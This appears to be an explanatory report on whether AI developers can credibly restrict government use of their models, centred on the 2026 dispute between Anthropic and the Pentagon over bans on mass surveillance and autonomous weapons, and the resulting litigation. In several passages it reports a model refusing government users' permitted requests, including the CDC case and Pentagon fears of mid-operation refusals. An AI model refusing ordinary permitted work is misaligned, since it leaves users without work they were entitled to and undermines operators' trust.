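# Can AI developers credibly limit how government customers use their models?

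## What is a usage restriction on a government customer, and what would make it credible?

A usage restriction is a condition of sale in which an AI developer, the company that builds a model, forbids a customer to use it for a stated purpose. Governments buy large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, for ordinary office work. Their armed forces and intelligence services also use them to analyse foreign intelligence. Most of the argument in the United States has been about restrictions on two uses, mass surveillance of the country's own people and autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision.

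Developers put such terms in contracts with all their customers, and they have the usual legal remedies if an ordinary customer breaks them. A state is harder to hold to a promise because it makes the law that governs the contract and can punish a supplier that displeases it. In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, refused to drop those two restrictions for the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since 2025). The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. Litigation between the two was still running in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

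### How a government gets a model

An agency can buy directly from the developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A month later Anthropic announced an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, to supply all three branches of government.

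An agency can also get the model from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power and offers models. In 2024 Anthropic put two models on Amazon's cloud region for government and on a separate Amazon marketplace for the intelligence agencies, according to its announcement *Expanding access to Claude for government*.

The last way a government customer can get a model is through a contractor that builds it into its own product. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with the software company Palantir, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The chain of contracts between the developer and the agency can be long, and the contracts in it can be weak.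 *GSA's New AI Clause*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs but has only a click-through agreement with the AI developer, which it had no chance to negotiate.

When a developer sells directly to an agency, the agency accepts the developer's terms. If the agency instead gets the model through a contractor, the contractor accepts those terms, and a restriction binds the agency only if the contractor passes it on.

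### Where the restriction sits

Most developers start from a public usage policy, a standard list of prohibitions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who get access through cloud providers and authorised resellers. Read literally, it would rule out much of what armies and security services do. Users may not develop software for targeting or fire control, or track a person's movements, communications or associations without consent. The tracking ban extends to battlefield management and predictive policing.

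A developer that wants such customers therefore has to write exceptions, usually in a negotiated contract or a separate version of the policy. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. In 2024 Anthropic let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing covert influence campaigns, but kept its bans on weapons work, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's platform partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic and the Pentagon had thus agreed to loosen the restrictions considerably before they fell out, but the Pentagon's version had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous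 warfare.

A usage restriction is a promise by the customer about how it will use a model, and the software may do nothing to enforce it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, for Pentagon work, Anthropic's policy is "a purely contractual limit". Refusals, by contrast, come from a model's training or from filters around it, and they occur whatever the customer has signed. In 2025, for example, Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

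### Two clauses

Two short clauses, both simplified, show what the parties are arguing about.

> Customer shall not use the model to track a person's location, communications or associations without that person's consent.

> Customer may put the model to any lawful use.

The first condenses a term in Anthropic's public policy. The second is an "any lawful use" term, which lets a government customer use a model for any lawful purpose, with no further limit from the developer. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the Department of War (2026) ordered its officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The GSA proposed a similar term for civilian purchasing in March 2026. According to Baker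 Botts, its draft clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting commercial terms. The GSA retreated from that licence in a revised draft in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The two clauses overlap more than the dispute over them suggests, because both prohibit tracking that is already illegal. They differ where the law permits the tracking, or where lawyers disagree about whether it does. A dispute under the first clause is about what the customer did, while a dispute under the second is about whether it was legal, which the government's own lawyers decide first. Congress can also widen the uses allowed under an "any lawful use" clause by passing a statute, without any change to the contract.

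There are serious arguments on both sides about who should set the limits. Anthropic held that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Pentagon officials held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Whether a restriction is credible is a separate question, because the strength of the reasons for it doesn't determine whether it will hold in practice.

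### Five questions about credibility

A limit is credible when outsiders have good reason to expect the parties to keep it even if a powerful customer presses for its removal. Outsiders matter because they include the people a surveillance ban is supposed to protect. They cannot read the prompts or, in many cases, the contract. A developer's sincerity is only weak evidence that a limit will hold. Outsiders can judge its credibility better by asking five questions.

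1. Is the forbidden use clearly defined? "Mass surveillance of Americans" has an obvious core and a very wide edge. It is unclear how many people make a mass, or whether analysing location data that a broker sells openly would count. A customer can always place its own project outside a vague term. Anthropic's public policy is more specific, since it names practices such as facial recognition, but a list leaves room for whatever its drafters did not think of.

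2. Who can waive the limit? If the developer alone can grant exceptions, the customer knows exactly where to press. Anthropic's policy leaves exceptions to the company's judgment, and the company can rewrite the policy itself. A limit in a statute is slower to remove, because a legislature has to vote on it, normally in public.

3. Would anyone notice a breach? For commercial customers Anthropic runs detection and monitoring, and the terms that Anthropic sets for buyers who come through a reseller oblige them to answer reasonable requests for information about their use. Claude Gov has only a limited safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts either.

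4. Can the developer refuse or stop service? Anthropic can throttle, suspend or terminate an ordinary account. Once a model is running on Pentagon systems, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. It does keep one lever. A deployed model is static, and an improved version has to come as a complete replacement, which the developer can decline to supply. The Department of War wants the latest models in service within 30 days of public release, so this refusal would hurt, at least for as long as no rival offers something as good.

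5. What does a breach cost the party that commits it? A customer that ignores a usage restriction may lose the service, provided that the developer finds out and is able to withdraw it. The officials who gave the order do not go to prison for breaking a supplier's usage policy.

The answers depend on one another. A heavy penalty deters nobody if a breach would stay hidden, and seeing every prompt is of little use to a developer that has no way to act on what it sees. A clear definition is perhaps the easiest of the five to supply, since it takes only drafting, but it has the least effect without the others.

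### Why compare developers with statistical agencies?

Governments faced a version of this problem internally long before AI developers existed. A statistical agency such as the US Census Bureau collects answers from households and firms and publishes totals. In return for the answers, it promises statistical confidentiality: nobody will disclose them in identifiable form or use them against the person or firm that gave them. Other officials have often wanted the answers anyway, since a file showing who lives at each address has many uses besides statistics. Like AI developers, the agencies had promised that something useful to the state would not be used for certain state purposes. Attempts to get around the agencies' promise span more than a century, so they provide a longer record than AI contracts do.

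*The (Real and Imagined) Bounds of Statistical Purpose* (Wood, 2026) treats the promise as a special case of purpose limitation, the principle that information collected for one purpose should not be used for another. The U.S. Code (2023) defines a statistical purpose as describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups without identifying the people or organisations in them. In administrative use, by contrast, an official uses a record to tax, regulate, investigate, police or pay an identified person or firm. The legal test is whether the use affects "the rights, privileges, or benefits of a particular identifiable respondent".

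Suppose a census form lists the ages of the children in a household. Counting the county's six-year-olds to plan classrooms is a statistical purpose, while looking up one family to check its tax return is administrative use. Both use the same record, which is part of the agency's microdata, the records on individual people or firms from which published totals are calculated. A language model can also serve both kinds of use, because the ability that lets it summarise a thousand survey responses also lets it compile a file on one person.

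Agencies keep the two kinds of use apart with a firewall, the legal and organisational separation between a statistical agency and the agencies that enforce, tax or investigate. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025), a standard guide from the scientific body that advises the US government, says the agency must control its data and the computers that hold them, so that no policy or regulatory office can reach individual records or even appear able to. If the agency also has to collect information for a nonstatistical task, it should keep that work strictly separate or ask the government to assign it elsewhere.

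On paper, statistical confidentiality does better on the five questions than a usage restriction does. A statute defines "statistical purpose", although Wood sorts the term's meanings in current law into eight overlapping elements and expects disputes over them to continue. An agency head cannot waive the rule, but Congress can, as it did when it opened census records for use in the conduct of the Second World War. An employee who knowingly discloses identifiable information faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both, according to the previous (2021) edition of the National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency*.

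### Where the comparison breaks down

A statistical agency sometimes has to resist the government it belongs to. It is exposed to pressure because it sits inside a department and cannot leave the government, but its position also gives it allies with official standing. Federal law requires the head of every agency to support statistical agencies in protecting confidentiality. If that fails, the National Academies advise the leaders of statistical agencies to turn to the secretary of their department, the Chief Statistician in the White House budget office and the oversight committees of Congress, as well as to professional associations and users of the data. An AI developer has no comparable claim on a cabinet secretary, but as an outsider it can decline to sell to the government and can sue it in its own name.

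The two also differ in that an agency holds records, while a developer sells a capability. An official who wants records has to ask the agency for them, so the agency learns of each request and can refuse it. A developer can still act as a gatekeeper when the model runs on its own servers, but after it has handed a model over for use on classified systems, the customer no longer has to ask for anything. A government that one developer turns down can also try another, whereas no other body holds a copy of the census that it might release on easier terms.

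The deepest difference between a statistical agency and an AI developer is arguably what each needs. The agency needs the public's answers, and the National Academies call a "credible pledge of confidentiality" essential to high response rates and accurate responses. A government that breaks the pledge puts its own statistics at risk, because the people the pledge protects can respond by lying or leaving the form blank. A developer needs revenue, and in a government contract the revenue comes from the party that the restriction binds. The people whom a ban on mass surveillance protects are not, as such, parties to the sale. They have nothing to withhold from the state if it breaks the term, though any who are the developer's customers or staff have leverage over the company.

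## Why did the Pentagon reject Anthropic's limits, and what happened next?

The Pentagon used Claude for about two years under Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It later called those two bans unacceptable. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon agency that vets contractors, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after an 18-month review. The Pentagon signed its agreement with the company in July 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that officials saw the bans as a security problem at the time.

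### From contract to ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025 over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic that it would first have to drop every usage restriction and let the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions in these talks but refused to drop the two bans.

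On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, made this bargaining position a general rule. The memorandum he issued required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services by early July. Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI would only have to meet the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a special, higher one. Hegseth put the order under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", next to a ban on models with ideological "tuning". From then on any concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to department-wide policy, which presumably left Michael less room to make one.

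Both sides also argued in public. In an essay that January, Amodei called for a hard line against the abuse of AI within democracies, and on 12 February he gave the New York Times an interview on the same theme. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the public dispute.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain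 risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, everyone affiliated with the Pentagon and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and take Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing in the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

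### What Anthropic refused, and why

By then the disagreement was narrow. Amodei wrote that agencies across national security were already using Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, and he wanted that to continue. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare concerned a different use, in which, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) described it, a system "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and fires.

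Anthropic wanted the weapons ban mainly because its training and testing had persuaded it that Claude was not reliable enough for this use, and a mistake could kill people. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations.

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance mainly on political grounds, though it also had a technical worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei counted mass surveillance among the few uses that "can undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Anthropic also told the district court that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

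These reasons don't carry the same authority. A manufacturer usually knows better than the buyer what its product can safely do, and a limit based on reliability should lapse once a better model passes the tests. But building a language model gives a company no special insight into how much surveillance a democracy should permit. On that question, Anthropic can hold a view and act on it within the law, like any other company or citizen, but nobody has to defer to it.

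### The week of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He gave agencies that relied on the products, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase them out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

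A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation on X. He went further than the President, declaring that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this included cloud companies through which Anthropic sells to the government, and it covered business unrelated to defence. Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

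Michael then wrote a four-page memorandum, dated 2 March. Nothing in the Pentagon's administrative record before that day identifies a supply-chain risk from Anthropic. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter announcing it the next day. The company received the determination itself on 19 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), ten days after it had gone to court. Hegseth relied on two laws, FASCSA and an older statute on Pentagon procurement, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

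Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". He emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks and extended the prohibition to defence contractors' current and future contracts.

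Judges have since disagreed about why officials acted against Anthropic. In August, the district court concluded that officials were punishing the company for criticising them in public. In September, the D.C. Circuit held, by two votes to one, that they were reacting to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term they considered essential.

### The Pentagon's case

A serious argument about democracy underlies the insults in the two posts. Voters choose the President and Congress, Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, and officers answer to both, but nobody elected Amodei. If suppliers can add their own conditions, the limits on American military power will depend on which company holds the contract. People who like Anthropic's two conditions might object to those of a supplier with different politics, such as one that forbids the use of its model to defend a particular ally.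 MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche of the Justice Department insisted in April that authority over the military does not belong to a technology company.

Pentagon officials also feared that Claude might fail soldiers during an operation. The D.C. Circuit's majority found ample support for this fear. Anthropic trains its own principles into Claude, and the resulting restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. In the majority's view, this left the Pentagon uncertain whether the model "would perform as needed and intended".

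Michael also told the district court that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two bans. If a swarm of drones were approaching a base and the only defence quick enough were one that picks its own targets, the commander could not sensibly wait for a company's staff to answer the phone and deliberate. Michael described the arrangement as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He also feared that Anthropic might alter a model's behaviour in advance to suit its moral judgments.

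Finally, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On this view, the limits prevented no planned use and only established that a supplier could set them.

### How well do the arguments hold up?

Anthropic's simplest reply is that a seller may decline to sell. The government can still do whatever the law allows with another company's product or its own. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, and both sides in the litigation accepted that the Pentagon could switch. "Veto" therefore overstates what Anthropic wanted, at least where the customer has alternatives.

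At the start of 2026, the alternatives to Anthropic's models were not ready. Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the Pentagon took about seven months to replace them. A supplier that is hard to replace can ask for a lot. But the danger to an ongoing operation was smaller than Michael's memorandum suggested, because Anthropic cannot switch off a model that is already deployed.

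Anthropic also argued that the law lags behind what AI can do, most clearly in surveillance. Investigators who may lawfully buy one data set about Americans can perhaps buy a hundred. People were once protected because no agency had the staff to combine all that data, but an agency with a capable model can do so without breaking any law.

An "any lawful use" term also ties the developer to weapons rules that the customer can partly rewrite. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is its own Directive 3000.09. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, has since required the head of the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

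The Pentagon argues that Congress should fix outdated laws, and that a company that fills the gap substitutes its own opinion for a vote. The Pentagon is right that Congress should have the final say, but it says less about what a supplier should do before Congress has considered the question. If Congress debated AI surveillance and expressly authorised it, Anthropic could no longer cite the gap in the law, but it could still object on grounds of conscience and refuse to sell.

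Anthropic also replied that its limits cover broad categories of use, not single operations. Amodei wrote that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". The distinction matters because officers can plan around a category they know in advance, but not around a supplier's unpredictable decisions. Anthropic presumably meant its offer to grant exceptions by telephone as flexibility, but deciding on exceptions one at a time means judging particular operations, which the company said it did not do.

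The facts of the incident overseas are less clear. Michael said that an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude during an operation in a comment to a Pentagon software supplier. The district court noted that Michael could name no step Anthropic took to stop the use, that the record does not show what the executive was worried about, and that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Such a question does not stop the military from using Claude, but a customer who hears it during an operation may reasonably wonder what the supplier will say next.

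The weakest point in the Pentagon's case is that its remedy, an "any lawful use" contract term, would not prevent what it feared, a model refusing in the middle of an operation. Such refusals come from the model's training, which the term does not change. Government lawyers came close to admitting this when they told the district court that the risk of a secretly altered model existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". They also conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. They repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but those did not involve Claude Gov.

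One defense of the Pentagon is that a supplier who objects to a use on principle has more reason to train that objection into its next model, so refusing a contract term would be evidence about its future products. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before deployment, which should catch crude tampering, but no test covers every prompt a soldier might type. That risk is a reasonable ground for preferring another supplier.

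The Pentagon's assurance that it had no plans for either use also helps its case less than it might seem. A government can refuse on principle to ask permission for things it doesn't intend to do. But its current intentions do little to protect people from surveillance unless something holds later officials to them, and a contract term was one way to do that.

The Pentagon is more persuasive in arguing that the government should make public policy, and Anthropic is more persuasive in arguing that a company doesn't have to help carry out every lawful policy. These positions are compatible because the government can set the rules and buy from a supplier that accepts them. Neither justifies requiring a defence contractor to stop using Claude in its unrelated commercial business.

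### What did the refusal cost?

After the designation, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The largest known agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, but the Pentagon did not owe the full amount, so Anthropic probably lost less than that on it.

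Customers outside the Pentagon also became worried. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and investors had similar concerns.

Anthropic's own forecast was far larger. It told the district court that if the measures stood in full, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The company was seeking an injunction at the time, so it had a strong reason to present the damage as severe. The forecast also assumed a ban as wide as the one Hegseth had announced, but the ban soon narrowed.

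- On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the formal letter applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, which left the vast majority of them unaffected.
- Justice Department lawyers then told the district court that defence contractors could keep using Claude for other work. Under the older of the two laws, a contractor could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.
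- At a hearing on 30 July a government lawyer conceded that Hegseth had no authority for the wider ban on dealing with Anthropic, according to Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

In April the D.C. Circuit had already called the harm "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". That may be fair as a description of Anthropic's finances, but it leaves out the contractors, whose trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some firms had to rebuild products that used Claude, and the associations feared that any of their members could be next. For other developers deciding whether to insist on limits, the threat of 27 February probably mattered more than the narrower ban that remained.

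The refusal also brought Anthropic some goodwill, which is harder to measure than the losses. When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, it mentioned Claude's app-store ranking and press commentary that the refusal had helped the company commercially. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. Downloads are weak evidence of support for the two limits, since a company that the President attacks by name gets a lot of free publicity.

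In the D.C. Circuit, outsiders filed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. The company's supporters included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic moral theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. Not all of them were defending the limits themselves. In the district court, the trade associations had objected mainly that the government could ruin a supplier without findings or process, and a firm can object to that without caring about autonomous weapons. Neither briefs nor downloads can show how ordinary voters see the matter.

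### Did agencies stop using Claude?

Many civilian agencies stopped using Anthropic's models within days. On 27 February the General Services Administration suspended them on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). By the end of the following week the Treasury no longer had the models, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

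The government then began to move back toward Anthropic. On 26 March the district court temporarily blocked the President's order and Hegseth's, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work, and ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports from about that time, which the district court cited, NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to use Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports were right, one branch of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model while the others were under orders to remove the old ones.

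Officials continued to send mixed signals into the autumn. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", but Michael responded that the company was still a designated supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

The Pentagon had the strongest objections of any customer, but it was among the slowest to stop using Anthropic's models. It used Claude for research and to sort and analyse intelligence, including in Maven, a data platform run by Palantir. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June officials were still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. The 180-day period ended on 1 September, before the Pentagon had finished replacing Claude. Ten days later, officials expected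 to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The removal had taken longer than planned because Claude was built into so many systems, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of the BBC's story. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to. The FASCSA designation remained in force in the meantime.

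Anthropic never agreed to drop its two limits, so the Pentagon presumably remained formally bound by them for as long as it ran the model. Anthropic cannot know whether the Pentagon observed them during those seven months, because it could not see the prompts.

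## What may the US government lawfully do to a supplier that insists on limits?

The Pentagon could have replaced Claude with little legal risk. Even Judge Rita Lin, who ruled against it in August, called it "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". But officials also wanted to keep Anthropic out of other companies' work for the military, which required specific legal authority. The government has five main options when a supplier insists on limits. From least to most forceful, it can decline to buy, end a contract early, designate the supplier a risk under 10 U.S.C. 3252, exclude it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), or compel it to deliver under the Defense Production Act.

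### Declining to buy and ending a contract

An agency needs almost no justification for declining to buy from a supplier. Since *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court has treated the government much like a private purchaser, which may pick its suppliers and set its terms. If an agency makes "any lawful use" a condition of a contract, a developer that refuses the term loses that sale but can still bid for others. The developer may protest to the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, or to the Court of Federal Claims, but both usually accept an agency's account of what it needs.

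The government can usually end a contract early even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, because standard federal contracts let it terminate "for convenience". Under the usual clause for commercial products, it pays for the share of the work already done and for reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest. A supplier that objects generally has to show bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion, and even if it succeeds, it normally gets money rather than its contract back. Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", a flexible kind of contract outside most procurement rules, so the Pentagon's right to end it depended on the agreement's own terms.

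The First Amendment limits the government's use of both tools. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which involved a rubbish collector who had criticised his county's board, the Supreme Court held that the amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for what they say. Courts weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President, its lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin wrote that earlier cases had already established that it could not.

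The law protects a developer's usage restrictions much less than it protects the developer's criticism. An agency that rejects a product because it dislikes the terms of sale is making an ordinary purchasing decision, even if the developer has good reasons for those terms.

### Designation under section 3252

Congress passed what is now section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The law targets adversaries who might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, for instance by planting harmful functions in it. Such systems include those used for intelligence, command or weapons. The government ordinarily bars a contractor through debarment, which requires it to give the company notice and a chance to respond. Section 3252 omits those steps, presumably because Congress had foreign spies and saboteurs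 in mind.

The head of the Pentagon must instead satisfy internal checks. He must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell committees of Congress which other measures he considered and why he rejected them. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

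A designated supplier cannot provide technology for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. The designation does not extend to other agencies or to contractors' unrelated business. The supplier can ask a federal district court to set the designation aside, although judges defer a good deal to officials on security.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside Anthropic's designation. Judge Lin held that section 3252 applies to covert acts and hacks, not "overt, public positions regarding contract terms". A vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. The Pentagon had argued that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, but Lin found no evidence to support that inference.

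Hegseth had also skipped the internal checks. He declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Officials wrote it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result. Their reasons changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only of the risk in future versions.

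Lin granted summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on all but one of Anthropic's claims. She rejected the argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using the company's products, but found the order unlawful on other grounds. She also ruled for some agencies that had taken no final action. Her injunction bars the other agencies from carrying out the order, but they may still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

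Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason to change vendors, which her ruling allows, but it is poor evidence that an adversary may sabotage a weapons system, the risk section 3252 covers.

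### Exclusion under FASCSA

FASCSA gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power, but it defines the risk more broadly.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
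| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion |

Under FASCSA, an agency head must normally give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. If national security makes the matter urgent, the agency head can exclude the supplier first and hear its response afterwards, as Hegseth did. The exclusion keeps the product out of the Pentagon's information systems, including those that contractors run for the Pentagon. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit.

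Court review is slow, but the exclusion takes effect at once. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April left the exclusion in place while the case went on. According to MeriTalk, the judges did not want "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during an armed conflict. The same three judges decided the case on 25 September, more than six months after Hegseth's determination. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

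The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because it was applying a broader law. It also demanded less from Hegseth on alternatives, holding that he could make "a clean break" without examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, had called the designation a show of force "that will not stick". That prediction was right about section 3252 but has so far been wrong about FASCSA.

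### Can a supplier "manipulate" its own product openly?

The dispute in the D.C. Circuit was mainly about two verbs in FASCSA, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Anthropic argued that the words imply bad intent because Congress was thinking of hostile states and other bad actors. The majority read them neutrally, taking "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA.

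The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said that under these definitions the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it has no hidden switch to turn off a deployed model. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot be expected to keep using an old one "trapped in amber".

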